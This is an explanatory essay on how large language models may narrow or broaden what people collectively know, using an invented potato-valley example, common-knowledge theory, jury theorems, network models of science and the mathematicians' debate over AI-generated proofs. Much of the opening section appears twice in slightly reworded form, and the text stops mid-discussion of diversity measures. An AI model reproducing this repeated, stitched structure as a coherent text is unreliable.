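# How large language models may change what people know, and how to tell whether the change is harmful

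## What is the human knowledge graph, and where do language models enter it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (from Google) and Claude (from Anthropic) run on these models, and search engines now show model-written summaries above their lists of links. People ask these systems questions they would once have taken to a book, a web page, a colleague or a research paper. They may become better informed, since they can get an answer to their particular question in seconds. They may also collectively know fewer different things, if millions of them get much the same answer and don't read the sources behind it. To find out which is happening, we need a way to describe what a whole population knows.

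The *human knowledge graph* is a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points with lines between them. The points are people, claims and documents, and the lines show who knows what, who cites what and who learned from whom. Nobody could draw the whole graph, but small pieces of it are easy to draw.

### A valley of potato growers

In an invented valley, farmers grow potatoes and fight blight, a disease that spreads from field to field. The claim that copper sprays hold blight back appears in thousands of books and web pages. A local claim, that the crop escapes the worst of the blight if everyone on the north slope plants two weeks early, appears in a 1987 growers' bulletin and in a recent paper by Ana, a plant scientist, who cites the bulletin. Ben, a farmer, heard Ana explain it at a growers' meeting. Chloe, a student, has just arrived and knows only about copper.

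The valley's graph has three kinds of line. Knowledge lines connect people to the claims they know. Ana, Ben and Chloe all know about copper, but only Ana and Ben know about early planting. A citation line runs from Ana's paper to the bulletin. Without it, Chloe could read the paper and have no way to trace it back to the bulletin. An awareness line connects Ana and Ben, who each know that the other knows about early planting because they sat in the same room. This matters because a farmer who plants early alone gains little.

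Computer scientists use "knowledge graph" more narrowly, to mean a database that stores facts as triplets of thing, relation and thing ("Paris, capital of, France"). *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. Such a database doesn't record who believes a triplet, or who knows that others believe it.

### Two meanings of common knowledge

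The phrase "common knowledge" has a strict meaning in philosophy and economics and a loose one nearly everywhere else. The strict meaning builds on mutual knowledge, which a group has when each member knows something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone knows. When one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The students learn nothing new about the instructor from the remark, but they learn what the others know.

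Let Kᵢ(A) mean that person i knows A. A group has first-order mutual knowledge of A, written K¹(A), when Kᵢ(A) holds for every member. It has mutual knowledge of order m, Kᵐ(A), when every member knows Kᵐ⁻¹(A). A is common knowledge when Kᵐ(A) holds for every m. The philosopher David Lewis published the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and the economist Robert Aumann gave his own definition in 1976. Lewis later regretted the name, because his account requires only that people have reason to believe A and to believe that others believe it, so A may be false.

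The political scientist Michael Chwe gives the clearest reason to care about the endless chain. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) argues that people need common knowledge to solve coordination problems, where each person wants to act only if enough others do, and that this helps explain mass ceremonies and advertising on popular television. *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (Chwe, 2015), an essay posted by Henry Farrell, describes a test by Eric Arias in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. A radio-style soap opera against violence towards women had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it alone at home on a CD player, but it did have an effect when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. This fits Chwe's argument well, though publicity may not be the whole explanation, because neighbours who hear a programme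 together can also talk it over.

No human mind can hold an infinite chain of "she knows that he knows". De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, found that people take a shortcut and treat openly witnessed events as known to everyone at any depth of the chain. Participants read stories in which two people learned of an event such as a car crash. When both characters had watched it in each other's presence, participants were on average 87.7% certain that the characters knew of the crash and 72.5% certain of a belief with six layers of "knows that". Some participants overextended this shortcut, as 23.3% judged beliefs of any depth justified even when told that only one character knew about the other's knowledge.

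Guides to plagiarism use the loose meaning. California State University San Marcos's *What is common knowledge?* describes information that the average educated person accepts as reliable and that generally needs no citation, such as the Golden Gate Bridge being in California. In the valley, the two meanings apply to different facts. That copper sprays work against blight is common knowledge in the loose sense, and a textbook can state it without a source. Early planting is common knowledge in the strict sense between Ana and Ben, who heard it together, but anyone who published it would have to cite the bulletin.

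### How a model produces an answer

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. The model contains a fact only to the extent that these numbers make a true continuation more likely than a false one. What it can state from this training alone, without looking anything up, is called its parametric memory. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) showed how to extract some of this memory as a database. The method starts with a single person or place, prompts a model for facts about it, then repeats the step with the names that turn up. Between 82% and 92% of the facts collected this way were correct.

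The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. It also affects how long the answers are, what tone they take, and whether they offer one recommendation or several.

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a question comes in, software searches the web or a private collection and gives the documents it finds to the model, which can draw on them when writing its answer.

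### Why frequent claims crowd out rare ones

Suppose Chloe asks a chatbot without retrieval how to deal with potato blight. Its training text held 1,000 passages answering that question, 990 recommending copper and 10 recommending early planting. For each passage, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer in that passage. If the model gives copper the probability p, the total penalty is −990 log p − 10 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.99. A model that minimises the penalty therefore recommends early planting one time in a hundred.

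In practice the odds are often worse, because operators commonly make answers more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of early planting falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, the claim never appears in the answers, even though it makes up 1% of the text.

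Real models do not follow these frequencies exactly, because post-training and the details of the question both shift the odds. If Chloe mentions the north slope, the relevant passages are those that also mention it, and most of these may favor early planting. The rare claim is therefore easiest to get for someone who already knows part of it.

The sum also assumes that the model has learned the rare claim, which is doubtful. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as following a steep power law, in which a few things appear constantly and most things, the long tail, hardly ever appear. It finds that failures on the long tail have persisted while models grew larger and better on average. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) brings together earlier results, including three that bear on this problem. Kandpal and colleagues showed that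 a model's accuracy on a question rises strongly with the number of training documents that mention the question's subject. Yin and colleagues showed that well-known facts can suppress related obscure ones. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more, though repetition also helps.

Sahu and colleagues found the same pattern in databases. They turned triplets from five knowledge graphs into sentences, asked five models whether each was true, and averaged the results for each entry (a person, place or thing). Entries with more connections scored higher. For general facts like those in Wikipedia, most entries had a perfect score, but for pharmaceuticals and political events the most common score was zero. The test is generous, since a model that answered "true" to every sentence would pass, and answering "true" is easier than producing the fact unprompted.

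Most of this evidence is correlational, because developers generally do not publish their training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure topics on which sources disagree. It estimates exposure from a public collection of text, so it reports its findings on exposure as associations. The mechanism is well understood, though, and I know of no reason to expect the direction of the association to reverse.

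## What is the human knowledge graph, and where do language models enter it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Gemini (from Google) and Claude (from Anthropic) run on these models, and search engines now show model-written summaries above their lists of links. People ask these systems questions they would once have taken to a book, a web page, a colleague or a research paper. This may leave them better informed, since they get an answer in seconds that fits their question. But the range of things they know as a group may shrink if millions of them get much the same answer and don't read the sources behind it. Finding out which is happening requires a way to describe what a whole population knows.

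The *human knowledge graph* describes people, claims and documents as a graph in the mathematical sense, a set of points joined by lines. The lines show who knows what, who cites what and who learned from whom. Nobody could draw the whole graph, but small pieces of it are easy to draw.

### A valley of potato growers

In an invented valley, farmers grow potatoes and fight blight, a disease that spreads from field to field. The claim that copper sprays hold blight back appears in thousands of books and web pages. A second, local claim is that the crop escapes the worst of the disease if everyone on the north slope plants two weeks early. This claim appears in a growers' bulletin from 1987 and in a recent paper by Ana, a plant scientist, who cites the bulletin. Ben, a farmer, heard Ana explain it at a growers' meeting. Chloe, a student, has just arrived and knows only about copper.

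The valley's graph has three kinds of line. Lines of knowing run from people to claims. Ana, Ben and Chloe all know about copper, but only Ana and Ben know about early planting. A line of citation runs from Ana's paper to the bulletin. Without it, Chloe could read the paper but couldn't trace it to the bulletin. A line of awareness joins Ana and Ben, who sat in the same room, so each knows that the other knows about early planting. This matters because a farmer who plants early alone gains little.

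Computer scientists use "knowledge graph" more narrowly, to mean a database that stores facts as triplets of thing, relation and thing ("Paris, capital of, France"). *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term this way. Such a database doesn't record who believes a triplet, or who knows that others believe it.

### Two meanings of common knowledge

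The phrase "common knowledge" has a strict meaning in philosophy and economics and a loose one nearly everywhere else. The strict meaning builds on mutual knowledge, which a group has when every member knows something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Once one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, this becomes common knowledge in the strict sense: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The students learn about one another's knowledge from the remark, though they already knew what it said about the instructor.

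Let Kᵢ(A) mean that person i knows the proposition A. A group has first-order mutual knowledge of A, K¹(A), when Kᵢ(A) holds for every member. It has mutual knowledge of order m, Kᵐ(A), when every member knows Kᵐ⁻¹(A). The proposition A is common knowledge when Kᵐ(A) holds for every m. The philosopher David Lewis published the first full analysis in 1969, and the economist Robert Aumann gave a separate definition in 1976. Lewis later regretted the name because what he called common knowledge may be false. His account requires only that people have reason to believe something and reason to believe that others believe it.

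The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (1998) that people need the endless chain of common knowledge to solve coordination problems, where each person wants to act only if enough others do. He argued that this helps explain mass ceremonies and advertising on popular television. Chwe's later essay *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* (2015), posted by Henry Farrell, describes a test by Eric Arias in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico. An audio soap opera against violence towards women had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who heard it at home on a CD player, but it did affect people who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. The result fits Chwe's argument well, though publicity may not be the whole explanation, because neighbours who hear a programme together can also talk it over.

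No human mind can hold an infinite chain of "she knows that he knows". *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) found that people instead treat openly witnessed events as known to the witnesses at any depth. Participants read stories in which two people learned of an event such as a car crash. When both characters had watched it in each other's presence, participants were on average 87.7% certain that the characters knew of the event, and still 72.5% certain of a belief with six layers of "knows that". Participants sometimes overreached, judging beliefs of any depth justified 23.3% of the time even when only one character knew that the other knew.

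Students meet the loose meaning of common knowledge in guides to plagiarism. *What is common knowledge?*, a guide from California State University San Marcos, describes it as information that the average educated person accepts as reliable and that generally needs no citation, such as the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in California. In the valley example, it is common knowledge in this loose sense that copper works against blight, so a textbook can state it without a source. Early planting is common knowledge in the strict sense between Ana and Ben, but anyone who put it in print would have to cite the bulletin.

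### How a model produces an answer

Developers begin by collecting a very large body of text and adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the word that comes next in the text. They don't enter facts directly, so the model contains a fact only to the extent that its parameters make a true continuation more likely than a false one. Parametric memory is what a model can state from this training alone, without looking anything up. *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) extracted some of this memory as a database in the form of a graph, by starting from a single entity, prompting a model for facts about it, and expanding outwards. The resulting graphs had a precision of 82% to 92%.

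Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training, on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. It also affects how long the answers are, what tone they take, and whether they offer one recommendation or several.

Many systems add retrieval, an approach usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, software searches the web or a private collection and passes what it finds to the model, which can draw on those documents when it writes its answer.

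### Why frequent claims crowd out rare ones

Suppose Chloe asks a chatbot without retrieval how to deal with potato blight, and its training text held 1,000 passages answering that question, of which 990 recommended copper and 10 recommended early planting. For each passage, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that passage's answer. If the model gives copper probability p and early planting 1 − p, the total penalty is −990 log p − 10 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.99. A model that fits the text perfectly therefore recommends early planting one time in a hundred.

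In practice, early planting may come up even less often. Operators can make answers more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature (T). The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.5, the chance of early planting falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, the claim never appears, even though it accounts for 1% of the text.

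Real models do not follow frequencies this closely. Post-training and the wording of the question both change how likely a model is to give each answer. If Chloe mentions the north slope, the relevant passages are those that also mention it, and early planting may be the majority view among them. So the model is most likely to give the rare claim to someone who already knows part of it.

The sum also assumes that the model has learned the rare claim, which is doubtful. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as following a steep power law, in which most knowledge appears only rarely. Failures on this long tail of rare knowledge have persisted while larger models improved on average. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) brings together earlier results, including Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy on a question rises strongly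 with the number of training documents that mention its subject. Yin and colleagues found that well-known facts can suppress related obscure ones. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more, so size does help.

Sahu and colleagues found a similar pattern in databases. They turned triplets from five knowledge graphs into sentences, asked five models whether each was true, and averaged the results for each person, place or thing. Entries with more connections scored higher. Most entries had a perfect score for general facts from Wikipedia, but the most common score for pharmaceuticals and political events was zero. The test is generous, since a model that answered "true" to every sentence would pass it.

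Most of this evidence is correlational, because developers generally do not publish their training text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure matters where sources disagree. It has to estimate exposure from a public collection of text, so it reports its findings on exposure as associations.

Developers can work against the tilt. When Sahu and colleagues trained three small models further on facts from the databases, the average score rose from about 50 to 62, and to 69 when they favoured facts about entities that the models probably did not recognise. Retrieval is the more common remedy. *RPDR* (2026) uses it for questions about rarely mentioned subjects, on the grounds that models tend to confuse obscure facts with popular ones. With retrieval, Chloe's answer depends less on how often people have repeated a claim and more on whether the bulletin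 is online, whether the search ranks it high enough, and whether the model uses it.

### Where a model can change the graph

One of the four points where a model can alter the graph is what a reader sees, because the model's answer comes between Chloe and the documents. If the model answers from parametric memory, she will probably hear only about copper. If it has good retrieval, she may get a 1987 bulletin that she would never have found alone, which would add a line to the graph.

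It may also affect what the reader retains. Chloe adds a line of knowing to the graph only if she remembers the claim next season, and reading a finished paragraph takes different mental work from comparing three pages to reach the claim.

If Chloe then writes a thesis with the chatbot's help, the model influences whether she cites the bulletin, Ana's paper, a famous textbook, or a work that does not exist, which researchers call a hallucinated citation.

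Her thesis becomes text for later readers and models. If it mentions only copper, the count goes from 990 in 1,000 to 991 in 1,001. One such thesis makes almost no difference, but a great many could contribute to a lasting shrinkage in what people know, or knowledge collapse.

Lines of awareness differ from the rest because a person can learn something without learning who else knows it. A chatbot could tell every farmer on the north slope, one by one, to plant early, and none of them would know that the others had heard.

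In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) name three mechanisms of harm that act at these points: persuasion, cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a machine) and feedback loops between people and models. They also think AI could improve how people form beliefs more than any earlier tool has, but that this won't happen by default.

### How many people ask, and for what

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* reports that Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July 2026.

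OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages into "asking" (seeking information or clarification), "doing" (wanting the model to produce something) and "expressing" (everything else). Outside work, asking is the largest category, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026); at work, people are more than twice as likely to want something done. An earlier study by OpenAI and Harvard, summarised in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, found that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of conversations within a year. These figures cover individual accounts, not company ones, and cannot show whether a question to ChatGPT replaced a library book, a web search or no enquiry at all.

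Surveys include people who do not use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so daily. Pew Research Center's (2026) breakdown of the same survey shows that 42% of all adults, or about six in seven users, used chatbots to search for information, while 20% sought medical advice and 13% got news. More people see generated text without choosing to use a chatbot. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries in search results, and another one in ten were unsure whether they had. Three in ten said chatbots help keep them informed and 5% said chatbots hurt, though people are poor judges of what they have missed.

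News is still a small part of this. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% across the countries it surveys, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call them their main source. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents, including those who never use chatbots, say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news source, compared with 19% from search engines. Only 9% of people in these markets use chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten of those users say they always or often click through. They are also more likely than search users to say they click to check the story or find out about its source.

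## When is a change in what people know harmful?

Suppose a third of the farmers in the potato valley believe that planting at the full moon prevents blight. They ask chatbots about it, learn that it doesn't work, and drop the idea. The farmers are better off, even though there is now one fewer claim in the valley and any measure of variety, such as Hill-Shannon diversity (the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the sample), will fall. Opinion narrows in this way whenever scientists settle a question. Doctors now accept that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of peptic ulcers, and they prescribe antibiotics. If a fifth of them still blamed stomach acid alone, medical opinion would be more diverse, but some patients would stay ill.

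Narrowing can help even when nobody held a false belief. The north-slope farmers gain from early planting only if nearly all of them do it, so they do better with one shared date than with five equally sensible ones. Units of measurement and names of plant diseases are similar, because agreeing on one option matters more than which option it is.

Whether a change is a loss also depends on the baseline, which is what people would have read, learned or cited without the model. It is easy to choose a baseline that makes the past look better than it was. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans remembers fetching books from a university library in the 1980s and sometimes finding the books next to them more useful. Online search ended that habit long before chatbots arrived, so for most people today the fair comparison is with a search engine, or with never asking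 the question.

### Standards for judging a change

The most obvious standard is whether people's beliefs are accurate. Copper protects healthy potato leaves but does not cure infected ones, so a farmer who thinks it is a cure will spray too late, and a chatbot that corrects this belief does some good. Accuracy also covers how confident people are. Someone who is certain about a question that divides experts has misjudged the evidence, even if they turn out to be right. Accuracy is not enough, though, because a population that believed only ten things, all true, would meet this standard perfectly.

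Breadth is the range of worthwhile claims within people's reach, and it can grow for each individual while shrinking for the group. Suppose 100 farmers each learned three ways of fighting blight from their families, and together they know 40. The next generation learns from a single chatbot, which teaches everyone the same five. Each farmer knows more methods than her parents did, but the group now knows 5 instead of 40. Many of the 35 lost methods were probably useless. The loss becomes serious if a new strain of blight appears that one of them would have stopped and the remaining five can't.

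People also need to be able to trace a claim to its source. If the 1987 bulletin reports a trial on one slope in two wet years, a reader who follows Ana's citation can see that the advice may not suit a drier valley. A farmer who has only heard "plant early" can't see that, and she won't hear about it if the growers later withdraw the bulletin.

Somebody had to run that trial and write it up, and knowledge stays current only if people keep doing such work. If farmers take every question to a chatbot and stop publishing what they find in their own fields, nothing looks wrong for years, until the disease changes and the advice is out of date. A survey of what people know this year would not detect the problem.

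A change may also harm some communities more than others. Imagine that a minority of the valley's farmers speak another language and have written down little of what they know. If a tenth of the valley's claims vanish at random, everyone loses a little. If the lost tenth is everything the minority knew, diversity could fall by the same amount, but the minority would bear the whole loss. It is harder to say what fair representation would require, because a model could represent communities in proportion to their numbers, the documents they have written, or the evidence for what they believe, and these give different results.

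### Why independent errors matter

A group can correct its members' mistakes only if they do not all make the same one. Suppose 101 farmers vote on whether to plant early this year, and each farmer, deciding alone, has a 60% chance of finding the right answer. The number who are right follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 60.6 and a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only when 50 or fewer farmers are right, which is about two standard deviations below the mean, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

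Now suppose all 101 farmers consult the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and follow its recommendation. Each farmer's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the vote is now unanimous and is right only when the chatbot is, so the group's error rate rises from 2% to 20%.

The damage starts well before everyone uses the chatbot. If 20 farmers follow it and the other 81 decide for themselves, the group is right about 87% of the time. With 30 followers the figure is about 81%, because when the chatbot is wrong, the other 71 rarely favor the right answer by enough to outvote its followers. Using several chatbots helps if their errors are independent. Farmers who split evenly among three of them, each right 80% of the time, reach the correct majority about 90% of the time, but getting back to 98% takes nine chatbots. Real chatbots probably do worse, since developers train them on overlapping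 text. The mathematician Najib Idrissi gives promising proofs to two or three other models to look for mistakes, but warns in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that the models' errors are not independent and their agreement does not show that a proof is correct.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* recounts. It needs a choice between two options, a majority vote, and voters who are both competent and independent. The farmers' example depends heavily on these conditions:

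- If each farmer were right only 51% of the time, the majority would be right about 58% of the time, and following the chatbot would be a large improvement. At 40% the majority would almost always be wrong.
- Farmers were never fully independent. They read the same almanac and talk over the same fence, so the true baseline is below 98%.
- A chatbot that was right 99% of the time would beat the vote. That is plausible for well-documented questions and much less so for the long tail.

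Independence is also hard to combine with competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the two are in fundamental tension, which undermines most theorems of this kind. People usually get better at a question by sharing evidence, but those who share evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

A weaker version of the argument applies even when people don't vote, which is the case for most knowledge. When the chatbot is wrong, nobody in the valley has the right answer. Before the chatbot, about 60 farmers had it, and by August the others could see from those farmers' fields that they were right.

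### Agreeing too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled how a community learns from results like these, and found that it can learn too quickly. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with an example. An old drug works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better. In every round she gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better, then updates her belief by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with.

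Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it, so if they all come to prefer the old one, they never discover their mistake. Bad luck can cause this, because a doctor who gives the better drug to 1,000 patients will see fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. When every doctor sees every result, a bad run near the start can lead the whole group to abandon the new drug at once. If the doctors instead form a ring, and each sees only two neighbours' results, some of them miss the bad run and keep prescribing the new drug. Their results can eventually persuade the others to return to it. Zollman (2007) concluded that in some contexts a scientific community is more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, though it reaches the right answer more slowly.

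The ring preserves what philosophers call transient diversity. The doctors need to disagree long enough to test both drugs, and then agree. In a later version of the model, groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

The history of peptic ulcer disease is the stock example of information spreading too well. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he used a stain that shows *H. pylori* poorly. On the usual account, his widely read study persuaded researchers to abandon the correct bacterial theory of ulcers for some twenty years. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) argue in *Rethinking the History of peptic ulcer disease* that researchers had given up on bacteria before Palmer published. If so, the story is a poor example of information spreading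 too well.

The model's result is sensitive to its parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues reran it with different numbers. With ten doctors, raising the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage was gone. This makes sense, since at 52.5% a doctor sees fewer than 500 successes only about one time in twenty. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1%, the ring found the better drug every time and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group, and many patients would get the worse drug in the meantime.

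Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when learning is hard because there are few researchers, little data, or theories that perform almost equally well. Even then, they prefer other remedies, such as having some researchers keep testing the less promising theory, since these don't require anybody to ignore good data. They accept that some transient diversity is necessary in all the models they discuss.

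A good part of what a chatbot passes on is what people already recommend, so it is not much like a colleague who shares trial results. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models a closer case, in which scientists want to match their neighbours as well as follow the evidence. This generally makes them less likely to choose the better option, though there are exceptions, as when a scientist copies a neighbour's good choice before the evidence alone would have convinced her. Taken together, these models suggest that the danger of agreeing too early is greatest on obscure questions that few people study. Language models are also least reliable on those questions.

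### Answers without understanding

Chloe may learn from a chatbot that early planting works on the north slope. If she also understands that this is because the crop matures before the late-summer weather that spreads blight, she can work out that a fast-maturing variety might do just as well, and that early planting will fail in a year when the wet weather comes early. Someone who has only the answer can work out neither, so human understanding is a separate standard from accuracy.

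Mathematicians have been arguing over this standard since September 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize (De Toffoli and Duede, *After Math*, 2026). Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious award in mathematics, published a declaration. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

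The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. They object that companies treat solving them as a benchmark, when for mathematicians it is only a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight". Solving a famous problem used to take new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will disrupt this process. They also complain that solutions are announced in a rush, with no time to isolate the new methods or cite the earlier work behind them. This is also a failure of traceability.

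Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, goes further and calls an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little of the hoped-for effect because other mathematicians have not managed to understand it. A human wrote that proof, which suggests that the problem is unreadable proofs in general. Cohn objects that AI produces such proofs in bulk and that the profession gives people little credit for cleaning them up.

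Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) was written after the declaration had drawn thousands of signatures. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, a machine-checked proof is one more tool and understanding is partly a luxury, just as people use satellite navigation without mourning the skill of finding longitude. Nguyen's employer has a stake in the matter, but so do the medallists, who won their prizes under the system that AI is upsetting. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees with the medallists that understanding is the point of mathematics but thinks they have blamed the wrong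 party. Universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published, and machines are now very good at producing papers.

Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand. He is reluctant to tell the first group that their temperament is wrong. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, draws a related distinction between progress as working through a checklist of major problems and progress as an open-ended activity tied to human purposes. An AI system that solved every problem on the checklist would have finished mathematics only on the first view.

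Evidence cannot settle what mathematics is for, but it can test the declaration's prediction that a flood of answers will reduce understanding. A proof that nobody understands adds a true statement and takes nothing away by itself. It does harm if students and researchers stop doing the work that would have led them to understand the subject. The medallists give reasons to expect this but no measurements, which is perhaps unsurprising only months after the capability appeared.

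At about eleven, Gowers tried to prove the simplest case of Fermat's Last Theorem, failed, and learned a good deal about sequences of differences along the way. The exercise was useful even though Euler had proved that case more than 200 years earlier, but it depended on Gowers not knowing the proof, or at least not looking it up. A chatbot makes looking it up very easy.

Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, takes a middle position. Litt expects AI to surpass humans at most or all of mathematics soon, and thinks that human understanding could stall if institutions stay as they are. But a machine that answered every question would still not give people an understanding of the answers, so Litt sees more need than ever for people who work on that understanding. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, suggest how institutions might change, for example by judging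 candidates more on talks, discussion and oral exams and less on papers alone. In December, Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urged mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it.

### When the standards conflict

A change can be good by one standard and bad by another. In the voting example, every farmer became more accurate, but the group lost the independence that had made it reliable. Each farmer does better by consulting the chatbot, so none has a reason to resist, and the harm falls on the valley as a whole. Economists would call this an externality, like overfishing.

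Breadth and accuracy also conflict. Some rare claims are true, like the advice to plant early, and others are false, like the belief about the full moon. A chatbot that mentioned every minority view would pass on more falsehoods, while one that gave only well-supported answers would omit some local knowledge that is true but poorly documented. Fair representation also conflicts with accuracy when a community's traditional belief is mistaken. And if all the farmers plant on the same date, which helps against blight this year, they have no late-planted field to compare with, so they would not find out if the advice stopped being right.

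How much weight each standard deserves depends on the question. A traveller who wants to know a train time needs only accuracy. For an unsettled question in a small field, it may be worth giving up some accuracy now to keep a few people working on the unpopular answer.

Some of these conflicts can be avoided in practice. The farmers could each write down their own view before asking the chatbot, then vote based on what they wrote. The group would be right 98% of the time, so a farmer who followed its decision would do better than one who followed the chatbot. This works only while farmers are still right 60% of the time on their own. If years of asking the chatbot first reduced that to 51%, the vote would be right less often than the chatbot.

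## Which measures can tell a good change from a bad one?

Anyone who relies on the valley's vote therefore has to keep testing how often the farmers are right on their own. The other standards need testing too, and for each one a researcher has to decide what to count, find a baseline, and work out whether language models caused the difference.

### Counting distinct claims

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot about potato blight many times. Half the answers recommend copper, a quarter recommend resistant varieties and a quarter recommend destroying infected plants. That makes three claims, but the answers are less varied than they would be if each claim came up a third of the time. Hill-Shannon diversity adjusts for this:

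D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Variety can be measured as D = exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is a claim's share of the answers and Σ adds up over all the claims. With shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, Shannon entropy (−Σ p ln p) is about 1.04 and D is about 2.83, so the answers are as varied as 2.83 equally common claims would be. D is easier to interpret than entropy because a source with D = 6 is twice as varied as one with D = 3.

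Ecologists developed Hill-Shannon diversity to count species. It belongs to a family of measures with the formula (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q)), where p is each claim's share of the total. At q = 0 the formula counts the claims, as q approaches 1 it approaches Hill-Shannon diversity, and at q = 2 it gives 1/Σp², which depends mostly on the most common claims. The choice of q can reverse a comparison. If chatbot A recommends copper 90% of the time and ten rare remedies 1% of the time each, while chatbot B recommends four remedies equally often, A is more diverse by simple count, 11 to 4, but B is more diverse by Hill-Shannon diversity, 4 to 1.7. Newman and Peres-Neto describe the same problem for a conservation biologist who can protect only one of two communities, one with more species and the other with a more even mix. The choice depends partly on how much the biologist values rarity.

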